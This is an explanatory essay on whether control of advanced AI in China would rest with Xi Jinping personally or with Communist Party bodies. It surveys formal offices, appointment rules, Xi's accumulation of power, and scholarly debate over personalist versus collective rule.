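# Xi Jinping or the Communist Party: who would control advanced AI in China

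## The offices and organs that could control AI in China

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and Xi Jinping has led the Party since 2012. If artificial intelligence (AI) advanced far enough to give China's rulers much greater power, at home or abroad, that power could rest with Xi personally or with the Party bodies around him. Political scientists call the first arrangement personalist rule, a dictatorship in which the leader, rather than a party or army, decides policy and appointments and faces few checks from other elites. They call the second collective leadership, in which top leaders share decisions, with regular meetings, retirement ages and turnover. The Party adopted this practice after Mao Zedong's death in 1976. Both arrangements can operate through the same offices and under much the same written rules.

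### The Party, the state and Xi's three posts

China has a president, a cabinet and a legislature, but the Party stands above all three. Susan Lawrence's *China Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the United States Congress, calls this system a Leninist "party-state". The government carries out the Party's decisions. At every level down to the small town, the Party secretary outranks the head of government. A provincial Party secretary, for example, outranks the governor. The Party's Organization Department assigns people to posts in both hierarchies, and officials whose careers the Party manages in this way are called cadres. The armed forces formally serve the Party rather than the country.

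Xi holds three posts. He leads the Party as general secretary, commands the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and has been state president since 2013. The formal powers of these posts differ considerably. Under Article 23 of the Party charter, published in English by the Party journal Qiushi as *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), the general secretary has a chairman's role, convening the meetings of the top committees and presiding over the Secretariat, their working office. The head of the Military Commission, by contrast, "assumes overall responsibility" for its work. The presidency is the weakest of the three. Under the state constitution, published in English by China Daily, the president promulgates laws, appoints ministers and can declare war, but only to carry out the legislature's decisions.

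One person did not always hold all three offices. Before 1989 Deng Xiaoping, then the country's most powerful politician, ran the Military Commission without being general secretary. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, traces the change to that year's protests, which split the leadership and ended when the army used force on Deng's orders. Deng then gave all three offices to the incoming general secretary, Jiang Zemin, to strengthen him against rivals.

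The bodies around these posts fit together as follows.

| Body | What it does | Who formally chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress | Meets every five years, revises the charter, elects the Central Committee and the discipline commission | Party organisations, under procedures that the outgoing Central Committee sets |
| Central Committee | About 200 full members and 170 alternates; meets in plenums at least once a year; elects the top leaders | Party Congress |
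| Politburo | Acts for the Central Committee between plenums; 23 members in April 2026, two of them under investigation | Central Committee |
| Politburo Standing Committee | Seven members of the Politburo; the highest decision-making body | Central Committee |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces | Central Committee |
| Central commissions | Steer the ministries in one policy field each | The Party's top leaders |
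| Discipline commission | Investigates and punishes Party members | Party Congress |
| State Council | The cabinet: premier, vice premiers, state councillors and ministers | National People's Congress (the legislature), from nominations by the president and premier |

Each member of the Standing Committee oversees part of the system. Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, is premier and runs the ministries, and Ding Xuexiang is senior vice premier. Zhao Leji heads the legislature, and Wang Huning heads an advisory assembly. Cai Qi runs the Secretariat and the Central Committee's General Office, and Li Xi runs the discipline commission.

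The central commissions cut across this division of labour by coordinating ministries that would otherwise answer only to the premier. Xi chairs some of them, and other leaders chair the rest. Several began as "leading small groups". In 2018, Shirk counted eight such groups chaired by Xi. She described the group for economic and other reforms as a shadow State Council because it usually met every month and issued specific policies. In 2023, the Party created a central commission that directs science and technology policy, including AI. A ministry that runs a large computing network may therefore answer to both the premier and the chair of a Party commission.

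### Who can appoint and remove whom

On paper, the Party's leaders get their authority from the bodies that elect them. The Congress elects the Central Committee, which elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary, who must already sit on the Standing Committee. The Central Committee also decides who sits on the Military Commission. Article 16 of the charter reserves decisions on major national policies to the Central Committee, and Article 17 forbids any member, "whatever his or her position", to decide a major issue alone.

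Two thirds of the Central Committee must approve at a plenum before one of its members can be removed from a Party post as punishment or expelled from the Party. Between plenums the Politburo may act first and seek confirmation afterwards, and if the offence is a serious crime it can decide on expulsion alone. These rules also cover the general secretary, because he is a member of the Central Committee. The National People's Congress elects the president and can dismiss the president, the premier and the chairman of the state's military commission, which is in practice the Party's commission under a second name. But the Party draws up the candidate lists from which all of the legislature's nearly 3,000 delegates are chosen.

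In practice much of the authority flows downwards. Every member of the Central Committee has another job in the Party, the government or the army, and owes that job to the top leaders. The leaders therefore appoint the officials who elect them, an arrangement Shirk calls "reciprocal accountability". She compares it to the relationship between the pope and the cardinals, though a cardinal keeps the right to vote until the age of 80, whereas a Central Committee member serves at the pleasure of the general secretary and the Standing Committee. The elections also offer little choice, since the ballot for the Central Committee has only about 8% more names than seats. In 2007 and 2012 the leadership also held secret advisory polls of Central Committee members on who should join the top leadership. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself.

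The October 2026 plenum is a recent example of the two flows meeting. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Politburo presided, Xi reported on its behalf, and the Central Committee "fully affirmed" the Politburo's work. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, that the meeting also confirmed earlier purges and elected General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Xi's purges had already left Zhang as the only other member of the Military Commission. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics at the Asia Society, calculated that 74% of the Central Committee's members attended, the lowest share since Mao's time. Xi still took these decisions to a plenum, so the formal step still has some meaning. But the plenum acted after the decisions had been made, and because the session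 was closed, the unanimity in the communiqué is poor evidence of what the members thought.

Anyone who wanted to use the charter against a general secretary would meet further obstacles. The general secretary convenes the Politburo, which convenes the plenum. Under Article 46, a discipline commission that finds an offence by a member of the standing committee of the Party committee at its own level must send the case to the commission one level up, but the central commission has no commission above it. The charter's provisions on loyalty are also in tension. Article 10 bans personality cults and requires collective leadership, while Article 3 obliges every member to uphold Xi's "core position" in the Party.

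The Party's rules leave even less room for ordinary refusal. A member who disagrees with a decision may record a reservation but must still carry it out. A lower Party organisation may ask a higher one to revise an order, but if the higher one insists, the lower one must comply and not voice its objections publicly.

### Deng Xiaoping's cure for one-man rule

Most of the rules against one-man rule go back to Deng. In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a speech to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo on 18 August 1980, he blamed what had gone wrong under Mao more on the Party's institutions than on Mao's character (Deng, 1980). Mao's last decade in power, the Cultural Revolution, had brought mass persecution, much of it directed at the Party's own officials. Deng argued that sound systems could restrain bad people, while unsound ones could push even good people the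 wrong way. Mao himself had remarked that Stalin's abuses would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States, but he still didn't change China's system of leadership.

Deng argued that power had become concentrated in two steps. First, Party committees took over every decision in the name of centralised Party leadership. Then a few secretaries, above all the first secretary, came to make all of each committee's decisions, so leadership by the Party became leadership by individuals. Most officials could decide nothing and the few at the top had too much to do, which caused both paralysis and serious mistakes. Life tenure made these problems worse. It arose because the revolutionaries were young when they took power and nobody had written rules for their retirement.

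The remedies, some in the speech and some in later practice, were these:

- Terms and retirement. Deng wanted no leading official to hold any office indefinitely. Written rules later fixed retirement ages for officials and five-year terms, with at most two terms in the same position and three at the same rank.
- Regular meetings and votes. Committees were to settle major issues by majority, with the first secretary casting one vote like everyone else. The Central Committee, the Politburo and its Standing Committee began to meet on a regular schedule.
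- Delegation to government. Party committees were to stop issuing directives on matters that belonged to the State Council and local governments. Leaders were to give up double posts, beginning with Hua Guofeng, the Party chairman, who handed the premiership to Zhao Ziyang.
- Orderly succession. Older leaders were to find and train their successors while they were still there to advise them.

The smooth handovers of power from Jiang and Hu Jintao were once seen as proof that collective leadership was taking root, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics. When Jiang stepped down as general secretary in 2002, he became, in Shirk's account, the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being removed in a coup, although he kept the military chairmanship until 2004. Hu, his successor, gave up the party leadership, the military chairmanship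 and the presidency in 2012 and 2013.

Under Hu, the general secretary was only first among equals, and each member of the Standing Committee ran his own policy area. The leaders avoided questioning one another for fear of an open split, so policies clashed and corruption spread. By 2012, many in the elite welcomed the idea of a stronger leader.

Deng's design also had gaps from the start. He wanted to strengthen the Party's rule and rejected any Western separation of powers, so neither the courts nor the legislature could enforce the limits on a leader. Article 38 of the charter bars posts for life, but no document sets a term limit or retirement age for the general secretary. Deng did not follow the design himself and remained the country's preeminent leader, without the top Party post, until shortly before his death in 1997. Xi has since dropped several of the practices Deng introduced,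 and scholars disagree about how far they ever constrained the top leader.

### Four questions about control

A list of office-holders would have been a bad guide to who commanded the army in 1989. The general secretary then was Zhao Ziyang, who favoured a softer line towards the protesters, and the army obeyed Deng. "Control" covers several things that usually go together and sometimes come apart, and four questions separate them:

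- Who sets the aims? This is the person or body that decides what a programme or a system is for.
- Who can give orders that are obeyed? A decision has effect only if the people with their hands on the equipment, the money or the weapons act on it.
- Who can refuse, or remove the person in charge? A formal right counts here only if somebody could use it and survive politically. Quiet delay by subordinates counts too.
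- Who inherits? Leaders die or fall, and what they controlled passes to someone, by rule or by struggle.

Under pure personalist rule, the answer to the first two questions is the leader, the answer to the third is nobody, and the fourth has no settled answer. Under working collective leadership, the answers are committees and procedures.

Control of an AI system can be split among several offices. Suppose the state runs a national AI system that plans freight and electricity for the ministries. Xi tells the Standing Committee that the system must switch to military planning, and nobody objects. Xi has set the aim, but the system does not change until the responsible minister signs an order and the engineers who hold the access keys carry it out. Those engineers may listen only to the Party secretary of their own company. Once the system runs on military networks, the minister's orders no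 longer have authority over it, because officers answer to the Central Military Commission.

The minister can ask for a revision, and the engineers can report a technical fault and delay the work by a month, but neither can remove Xi. Only the Politburo and the Central Committee can do that, and most of their members may not know that the order exists. If Xi died that week, the vice president would immediately become president under Article 84 of the state constitution, but would not gain command of the system. The Central Committee would still have to elect a general secretary and choose a military chairman. Until it did, the engineers and whichever officers had reached the data centres would have working control.

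## The "core" leader and the end of presidential term limits

Xi became general secretary in November 2012 under the same collective leadership model that the Party had used for Hu. Ten years later he began a third term, with no apparent successor and with close associates in most of the other top posts. Some of the steps in between gave Xi written powers or removed written limits. Others broke unwritten customs or changed only how officials had to refer to him.

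| Date | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Xi takes the Party and military posts together and revises the Military Commission's work rules | Formal power |
| From 2013 | The anti-corruption campaign reaches the highest ranks | Broken norm |
| 2013 to 2016 | Xi takes five newly created posts | Formal power |
| October 2016 | "Core" title | Language |
| October 2017 | Xi's thought enters the Party charter | Language |
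| October 2017 | The military chairman's overall responsibility enters the charter | Formal power |
| March 2018 | The presidential term limit ends; four leading groups become commissions | Formal power |
| November 2021 | History resolution and the Two Establishments | Language |
| October 2022 | Third term as general secretary | Broken norm |

### Purges and new commissions

Xi started from a stronger position than Hu had. The outgoing leadership cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven, and five of the seven would be too old to stay on after 2017. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, takes this as a sign that senior figures wanted a strong leader, though perhaps not one as strong as Xi became.

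The anti-corruption campaign then removed many people who might have opposed him. The Party disciplined more than a million officials between the start of 2013 and October 2016, according to *Now China's "Core" Leader, Xi Jinping Looks to Dominate Leadership Shuffle*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Gueorguiev counts 35 full and alternate members of the 2012 Central Committee whom the Party punished for corruption, compared with four in Hu's entire tenure. Wen's *The Personalist Republic of China* names three of the most senior targets, all of whom received life sentences: Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee who had run the security services; Guo Boxiong, a former vice-chairman of the Military Commission; and Sun Zhengcai, Party secretary of Chongqing and a likely future premier.

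Xi needed no new power for this, because the discipline commission could already investigate Party members. But Gueorguiev argues that by pursuing men as senior as Zhou and Sun, Xi gave up a precedent that had shielded top leaders, and a successor could now treat Xi's own associates the same way. Anyone who considered resisting Xi risked investigation, even after retiring. The campaign also punished real corruption, and the totals don't distinguish people who were guilty from people who were politically inconvenient.

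By 2018 Xi held 12 top posts, seven of which Jiang and Hu had held before him. In the other five, which were new, he headed bodies for national security, economic and other reforms, cybersecurity and military reform, and commanded the armed forces' joint operations centre. In March 2018 the Party turned four of the leading groups under Xi into permanent commissions, covering reform, finance and the economy, cyberspace, and foreign affairs. Miller, in *Only Socialism Can Save China; Only Xi Jinping Can Save Socialism*, thinks this raised Xi's authority but not necessarily his power.

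The premier, Li Keqiang, lost the most from the change. Economic work that premiers had usually managed moved to the reform and finance bodies, according to a 2022 commentary from India's Vivekananda International Foundation. A minister who disliked a decision by one of these bodies could no longer expect the premier to reverse it. Xi still left some bodies to his colleagues. Li continued to head the National Energy Commission, and Zhao Leji took over the discipline commission in 2017. Gueorguiev concludes that Xi mostly worked around his colleagues' portfolios instead of seizing them. The Standing Committee kept its formal right to overrule any of the commissions.

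### What the military chairman took from the vice-chairmen

Xi's formal gains are clearest in the armed forces. Under Jiang and Hu, two uniformed vice-chairmen ran much of the Military Commission's business. Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here* describes how the military press began in late 2014 to contrast this "vice-chairman responsibility system" with a "chairman responsibility system" under Xi. The newer phrase means that the chairman personally answers for all the commission's work and makes its final decisions.

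The state constitution had contained the principle since 1982, but the Party charter left it out until 2017. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* explains why the omission could have mattered. The Party chooses its Military Commission four to six months before the legislature elects the same people to the state's commission. In that interval, the two bodies could have different chairmen, and in a crisis officers might not have known which to obey. The 2017 charter settled the matter in favour of the Party's chairman.

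The commission's work rules, which Xi revised at the first executive meeting of his new commission in November 2012, are more specific. The commission has not published them, but Snape draws on an article in a Chinese journal that sets out what the chairman must do:

- approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, major spending and the development of major weapons;
- sign every document that goes out in the commission's name;
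- approve each executive or expanded meeting and its agenda, and either chair it or pick the vice-chairman who does;
- approve any trip by a vice-chairman or member to inspect troops outside Beijing.

The vice-chairmen's role is to "assist" Xi, and they can no longer settle business on their own authority. The two generals need his signature to hold a formal meeting or visit a garrison, so they would find it hard to organise a refusal among other commanders.

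Other changes shortened the chain of command between Xi and the troops. Xi abolished the four general departments, whose heads had sat on the commission and had not always responded to orders from the centre. He replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands, and in 2017 the commission shrank from eleven members to seven. Units must now request instructions on major matters and report back on what they did. In 2018 the commission sent out six inspection teams solely to check compliance with the chairman responsibility system. Snape writes that officers who question a military reform now risk being accused of disloyalty.

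She also sees the system as an argument against splitting the top posts, as Deng and later Jiang did for more than a third of the three decades before Xi. Under the doctrine Xi has promoted, only one person can represent the Party's will to the army. That would make it harder for colleagues to take one post from Xi and leave him the other.

It is less certain how closely practice matches the rules. In *The Cult of Xi*, Mulvenon quotes an analyst with apparently good sources who said that Xi went to the commission's building at least twice a week and that the other members merely passed plans, some of which Xi had proposed himself. Mulvenon nonetheless wondered whether outside observers were too impressed by press releases. Xi's time in uniform was a spell as aide to a defence minister in the 1970s, so he still depends on professional officers to advise him and carry out his orders. The duty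 to ask for instructions can also cause delays if too many requests reach the top. In January 2026, during the purges of recent years, the army's newspaper accused two senior generals of trampling on the system, which suggests that the leadership did not take obedience for granted.

### The "core" title and Xi's thought

Deng introduced the title of "core" for Jiang in June 1989. He told colleagues that a collective leadership needed a core, and named Mao as the core of the first generation, himself as the core of the second and Jiang as the core of the third. Hu never received the title; official media referred to the Central Committee "with Comrade Hu Jintao as general secretary", and in 2012 they used the same wording for Xi.

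The campaign to call Xi the "core" began in the provinces. Miller's *"Core" Leaders, "Authoritative Persons," and Reform Pushback* traces it through local newspapers from January 2016, after a Politburo meeting had called on members to keep in line with the central leadership. The Party committees of Tianjin and Sichuan called Xi the core on 11 January, and those of Anhui and Hubei followed within days. Jilin, Chongqing and Beijing held similar meetings but did not use the title. At the legislature's session in March, at least four members of the Standing Committee repeated a slogan that included "consciousness of the core", but none of them called Xi the core. Sun Zhengcai, who presided over the Chongqing meeting, fell from power the following year. His fall should not be assumed to be connected to the omission, since Beijing's committee also left the title out.

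In October 2016, a plenum issued a communiqué calling on Party members to unite around the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping as the core", according to Xinhua's *Party members called on to unite around CPC Central Committee* (2016). CSIS considered this a greater achievement than Jiang's, because a patron had given Jiang the title, and only as the core of his own generation. But the Macau Daily Times reported that, under the same communiqué, collective leadership "must always be followed". The Diplomat's *In China, a Tale of Two Plenums* (2016) noted that the plenum's documents also stressed "democratic centralism", the Leninist rule that members may debate before a decision but must obey it afterwards.

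The title of "core" leader made opposing Xi more dangerous, although it gave him no extra vote or veto. A Politburo member could disagree with a general secretary as a colleague, but disagreement with the core was easier to portray as disloyalty to the Party.

In October 2017 the Party Congress added "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" to the Party charter. Mao was the only earlier leader to have a "Thought" under his own name added while he was in power. The Party added Deng's theory under his name after he died, and the doctrines of Jiang and Hu do not carry their names. Miller points out that the charter credits Xi's thought to the experience and wisdom of the Party and people, so Xi is officially its main author but not its only one. Even so, anyone criticizing a policy that Xi had tied to his thought now had to argue against the charter.

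### What the 2018 amendment changed

Article 79 of the state constitution used to bar the president and vice president from serving more than two consecutive terms. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress deleted that clause, which dated from 1982, but kept the five-year term. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) gives the result as 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions, one invalid vote and 16 delegates absent.

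The deleted clause applied only to the presidency, the weakest of Xi's three posts. Without the amendment, he would have had to give it up in March 2023, but he could have stayed on as general secretary and as chairman of the Military Commission, which had no term limits. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the vote had secured Xi a path to rule indefinitely, though the law already allowed him to do so through those two posts.

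The amendment that ended presidential term limits kept the two-term limit for the premier, the vice premiers and the legislature's leaders, and added one for the head of the state anti-corruption body it created. Miller infers that the drafters removed the presidential limit so that Xi could continue as president.

Shen Chunyao, a senior legislative official, gave the official justification at a press conference after the vote. According to Xinhua's *Constitutional Amendment Good for China's Enduring Peace, Stability* (2018), he argued that China had done well for more than 20 years with one person holding the presidency and the top Party and military posts, so the term rules for all three should match. This is a coherent reason for making the rules the same, but the leadership could also have done so by adding a two-term limit to the Party and military posts. A commentary in the People's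 Daily, the Party's newspaper, denied that the change meant life tenure but named no date or rule that would end Xi's time in office.

The amendment process gave several bodies a chance to object. The Politburo appointed a drafting group at an unpublicised meeting on 29 September 2017, before the Party Congress met. The Party then gathered 2,639 suggestions, the Politburo and its Standing Committee reviewed the drafts, and the Central Committee approved the text at a plenum in January 2018. Solinger (2018), in *A Challenge to the Dominant Portrait of Xi Jinping*, stresses that Xi amended the constitution instead of simply announcing that he would stay. Gueorguiev finds this choice puzzling for someone determined to seize power, because Xi could easily have evaded the rule but put it to a public vote five years early. He concludes that the amendment did more to signal Xi's intentions than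 to make them possible.

None of these bodies stopped the change, and their silence is better evidence of Xi's position than the text of Article 79. The vote itself is weaker evidence because Xi cast the first ballot in front of the delegates while censors removed criticism from the internet. The two votes against are therefore a poor measure of how many delegates had doubts. Six days later, Xi received all 2,970 votes in the presidential election, according to DW's *China's President Xi Jinping sworn in again* (2018).

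### The third term

In November 2021 the Central Committee passed the Party's third resolution on its own history, after Mao's in 1945 and Deng's in 1981. The formula of the Two Establishments came from this resolution. It establishes Xi as the Party's core and his thought as its guiding doctrine. The phrase soon appeared throughout the People's Daily, but it created no office or procedure, and the 2022 Congress left it out of the Party charter. That Congress did add a clause on Xi's core position to the charter, which turned language that began as praise in provincial newspapers into an obligation under Party rules.

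Retired leaders were another possible check, because they had kept a say in appointments under Jiang and Hu. In May 2022 the Party issued rules on its retired officials, and before the Congress it told them not to peddle influence or make negative political remarks.

The Congress met that October, and the new Central Committee gave Xi a third term as general secretary. He was 69. Under an unwritten norm known as "seven up, eight down", leaders could take another term at 67 but had to retire at 68. Xi had used the norm in 2017, when his ally Wang Qishan left the Standing Committee at 69 and other retirements opened seats for Xi's followers. In 2022 Xi set the norm aside for himself and General Zhang Youxia, who stayed on the Politburo at 72. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both with ties to Hu, left the Standing Committee at 67, though the norm would have let them stay.

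Li Qiang, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi replaced the departing members. All four had joined the Politburo in 2017, and Gueorguiev judged even that line-up to be heavily in Xi's favour. Zhao Leji and Wang Huning kept their seats. Wen describes the whole committee as staunch Xi loyalists, which fits the careers of some members better than others. Cai had been a protégé of Xi's since the early 1990s, while Wang had helped to write the official doctrines of Jiang and Hu before he worked on Xi's.

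Gueorguiev had warned in 2018 that outsiders often identify a leader's followers by their professions of loyalty, which every ambitious official has to make. The six other members of the committee could still outvote Xi under the Party's rules. But most of them owed their seats to him, and none had an independent following comparable to those Jiang and Hu had built.

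## Is Xi's China a personalist dictatorship?

By the end of 2022 Xi had more personal power than Jiang or Hu ever held, and few scholars dispute it. They disagree about what Xi overturned. Shirk thinks that the Party built real institutions after Mao and that Xi broke them. Fewsmith (2021) argues in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* that elite politics never became institutionalised. Others doubt that a stronger leader has made the Party weaker. The dispute over institutions bears on whether anyone could refuse an order from Xi, because the Politburo might start using its powers again only if it once had them.

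### The eight components of the personalism index

Political scientists often measure personalism with an index by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. For each dictator and year, coders answer eight essentially yes-or-no questions, four about the party and high office and four about the army and the security forces. A statistical model combines the answers into one score.

The model gives some answers more weight than others, so two leaders with the same number of yeses can have different scores. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) explains this kind of model for a companion index of elected leaders. The expected answer to a question is g(δ + βθ), where θ is the leader's degree of personalism, which nobody can observe directly. For yes-or-no questions, g turns the sum into a probability. δ reflects how often the answer is yes across leaders,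 and β reflects how sharply the question separates personalist leaders from the rest. In the index for democracies, founding one's own party has a β of 2.46, while having once held office as an independent has a β of only 0.54.

The same three researchers applied the index for dictatorships to China in an article for Good Authority (2018), written as the presidential term limit was disappearing. They concluded that Xi had not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship but was moving closer. Their article did not go through all eight questions. With later evidence added, the answers look roughly like this:

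| Component | What coders ask | Evidence on Xi | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High office | Does access depend on personal loyalty to the leader? | Since 2020, Party regulations have required Central Committee members to take the lead in upholding Xi as core | Yes |
| Origin of the party | Did the leader create the ruling party? | The Party dates from 1921 | No |
| Party executive | Does the leader control appointments to the party's top committee? | Associates of Jiang and Hu kept seats in 2017; Xi's own associates filled all four vacancies in 2022 | Largely in 2018, yes since 2022 |
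| Rubber stamp | Does that committee merely approve the leader's decisions? | The Standing Committee keeps its discussions secret | Disputed |
| Security apparatus | Does the leader control it personally? | Xi has chaired the National Security Commission since 2013 and purged the network of the former security chief | Yes |
| Officers' careers | Does the leader promote loyal officers or force others out? | Fewsmith counts 27 of the Central Committee's 40 military members retiring in 2017, 11 of them early | Yes |
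| Private forces | Has the leader created an armed force loyal to himself? | The armed police has answered only to the Military Commission since January 2018, but it existed long before Xi | No |
| Punishment of officers | Does the leader jail or kill officers without a fair trial? | Guo Boxiong received a life sentence from courts that the Party manages | Probably yes |

Several of these answers depend on judgement. Shirk found nine family friends and former colleagues of Xi among the 15 new Politburo members of 2017, while Fewsmith found ten close associates. Both inferred loyalty from careers. The item on punishing officers is also hard to answer, because it was designed for dictators who persecute officers from outside their own group. China Brief's *Terminal Authority* (2025) counts at least 45 people purged from the armed forces and parts of the defence industry between 2023 and July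 2025, and argues that Xi was probably rebalancing his own patronage networks.

Whether the Standing Committee merely approves Xi's decisions matters most for who controls policy, and it is the hardest question to answer. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, in a book that Perry (2024) reviews in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, argue that Xi has replaced the committee's deliberation with his own decisions. But they rely largely on Xi's published statements, which they compared with those of earlier leaders using text-analysis software. These statements are good evidence of how Xi wants the system to work, but weaker evidence of what happens in its meetings.

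The two clear noes are that Xi did not found the Party and has no private army. The first does not rule out personalist rule, since Stalin also inherited his party. But it is some evidence against it, because Good Authority cites research showing that an existing party resists its leader's attempts at control better than one the leader created. The lack of a private army limits Xi less while he is in office, since he already commands the regular army and the armed police. It matters more for the succession, because troops who obey the Military Commission's chairman can pass to the next chairman, whereas a force loyal to Xi personally might not.

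The dataset behind the index covers 1946 to 2010, so it has no score for Xi. Frantz and colleagues describe China as a formerly collegial regime that has become more personalist, but they score only democracies. In 2025 Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, which draws on the Oslo political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, listed China among the countries that have become personalist dictatorships, but it gave no score. It cited Xi's three top posts and the cult of personality around him. The cult is better evidence, because Jiang and Hu also held the three posts but neither had a cult on that scale.

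The 2018 assessment therefore looks out of date. It came before Xi's third term and before his associates took most of the seats on the Standing Committee, and nothing in the index has since moved away from personalist rule. But it is still unclear whether the committee can say no to Xi, and a higher score on appointments cannot settle that.

### Whether the Party had institutions to lose

Shirk bases her case on how leaders behaved, above all on the peaceful retirements of Jiang and Hu. She treated the October 2017 Party Congress as a test of the rules and found that several had held. Xi did not take Mao's old title of Party chairman. The Standing Committee kept its seven seats, all of which went to the most senior members of the Politburo, as at earlier congresses since 1997. The Party apparatus, the government, the provinces and the army kept their usual shares of the Politburo. If the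 rules had had no force, Xi would have had little reason to observe so many of them. Shirk suggests that he observed them partly to protect himself from a backlash among officials who had lost patronage.

Fewsmith thought the same Congress showed the rules weakening. Cai Qi and Yang Xiaodu joined the Politburo without having previously sat on the Central Committee. Only 78 of the old Central Committee's 205 full members (38%) kept their seats, when about half normally do.

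This dispute rests on a disagreement about what an institution is. For Fewsmith, a rule is institutionalised only if leaders can't easily change it, and that requires a third party able to enforce it, which the Party has never had. In his account, a balance among powerful rivals restrained earlier leaders. As premier in the 1980s, Zhao Ziyang could not appoint the head of the State Planning Commission, then the main economic agency, because of the informal balance between Deng and the veteran conservative Chen Yun. Hu Yaobang was general secretary but did not control the Party's Propaganda Department. Such balances lasted only as long as the people in them kept their standing.

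Even the handover from Jiang to Hu in 2002, the best evidence for institutionalisation, had little to do with rules, according to Fewsmith. Deng had chosen Hu ten years earlier. When Jiang forced a rival, Qiao Shi, to retire in 1997, Qiao told senior Party members about Deng's choice, which made it hard for Jiang to promote his own favourite. Jiang then had the Standing Committee enlarged from seven members to nine, which made room for two more protégés, and picked both vice-chairmen of the Military Commission. Hu never managed to put his own followers in those two posts during his ten years as general secretary.

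Leaders seem to have used the retirement age to remove particular people, but it may also have constrained them. Jiang introduced a limit of 70 in 1997, which removed Qiao, and exempted himself at 71. In 2002 the limit fell to 68, which removed Li Ruihuan, a popular member of the Standing Committee. But Czin (2025), in *Burying Deng*, points out that five years later the same limit kept Jiang's long-time adviser Zeng Qinghong from staying on the committee, which suggests that the rule had some force of its own. Smith (2021), in *On the Informal Rules of the Chinese Communist Party*, complains that writing on institutionalisation often fails to separate rules from other features of politics. The two are hard to separate in the case of the age limit, because twenty years of retirements at 68 could reflect a rule that leaders felt bound by, or a series of bargains that happened to end at the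 same number.

Czin agrees with Fewsmith that institutionalisation was always weaker than it looked, and adds that the Party wrote down the least important rules. The charter requires the Central Committee to hold a plenum every year, but the understanding that the most senior leaders would not face corruption charges was unwritten. The plenum rule gave the committee's members no say over when they would discuss the economy. Xi postponed the plenum on the economy that outsiders expected in autumn 2023 until July 2024, and still complied with the charter because the committee had already met in February 2023.

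Fewsmith is more convincing about enforcement, since nothing stopped Xi when he set the old practices aside. But Xi's changes still mattered. Fewsmith himself writes that Xi removed balances that had moderated earlier leaders, and he considers Xi's centralisation of power the fastest since Deng took over in 1978. He and Shirk largely agree about the present and differ more about what could come next. Shirk thinks that authoritarian regimes may swing between personal and collective rule, so China could return to collective rule. Fewsmith argues that every new leader has to build personal power to be safe, so a successor who wanted to share it would be taking a serious risk.

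### Party law and the Party's own account

Gueorguiev challenges the idea that Xi can gain power only at the Party's expense. He draws on Dan Slater's study of Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad, a prime minister who dominated a ruling party without dismantling it. Such a leader can pack committees with allies, rig the selection of successors, or move decisions to new bodies. All these methods keep the party's institutions in place, because the leader needs them to carry out decisions. Gueorguiev expected the damage to come later, as officials stopped voicing criticism and fewer capable successors rose through the ranks.

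Research on other dictatorships supports treating party rule and personal rule separately. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* used dozens of features of dictatorships to identify three dimensions: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Each regime has a position on all three, so China could be both a party dictatorship and a personalist one.

The growth of Party law is the main evidence that Xi has been building an organisation as well as a following. Party law consists of the Party's internal regulations, which it distinguishes from the country's laws. According to a Chinese text translated in CSIS's *On Governing the Party According to Regulations*, the principle that the Party governs itself by these regulations goes back to a plenum of the Central Committee elected in 2012, and Xi stressed it again in June 2015. *Intra-Party Rules* (Mittelstaedt,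 2024) examined 53 major regulations and 9,412 punishment verdicts. It found early attempts to define political and moral norms, then a tension from 2016 between expanding the rules and centralising power, and finally a deeper body of rules whose enforcement became more arbitrary.

If written rules bound the leader, all this would count against the personalist reading. Much of the new law has a different purpose:

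- The Party's 2004 regulations on members' rights gave off a "thick scent of democracy", according to an official study guide of the time. Snape, in *Regulations on the Rights of Party Members*, sets this beside the discipline commission's description of the heavily amended version, which stressed strict enforcement of discipline.
- South China Morning Post's *China revamps discipline inspection rules* reports that, under revised regulations, the "fundamental task" of inspectors is to safeguard Xi's core status, authority and leadership.
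- Council on Geostrategy's *The Chinese Communist Party at 100* describes a campaign that told members to study the Party's rules and another that told them to study Xi's speeches, even though doing one might undermine the other.

*Disorientation for the New Era* (2020) finds a similar conflict in discipline work, where leaders want clear procedures but also want the freedom to act politically. The new rules constrain provincial officials, who face penalties for breaking them, but for Xi they are mostly tools. They are still the Party's rules, though, and a later leadership could replace Xi's name in them and keep the rest.

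A stronger organisation does not always obey, either. Alfred Chan, whose work Perry also reviews, notes that lower levels still evade central policies and that Xi has often denounced officials for ignoring orders. China Brief describes officials "lying flat", or complying only on the surface. Such evasion limits what any leader in Beijing can get done, but it does not give any other leader the power to set a different policy.

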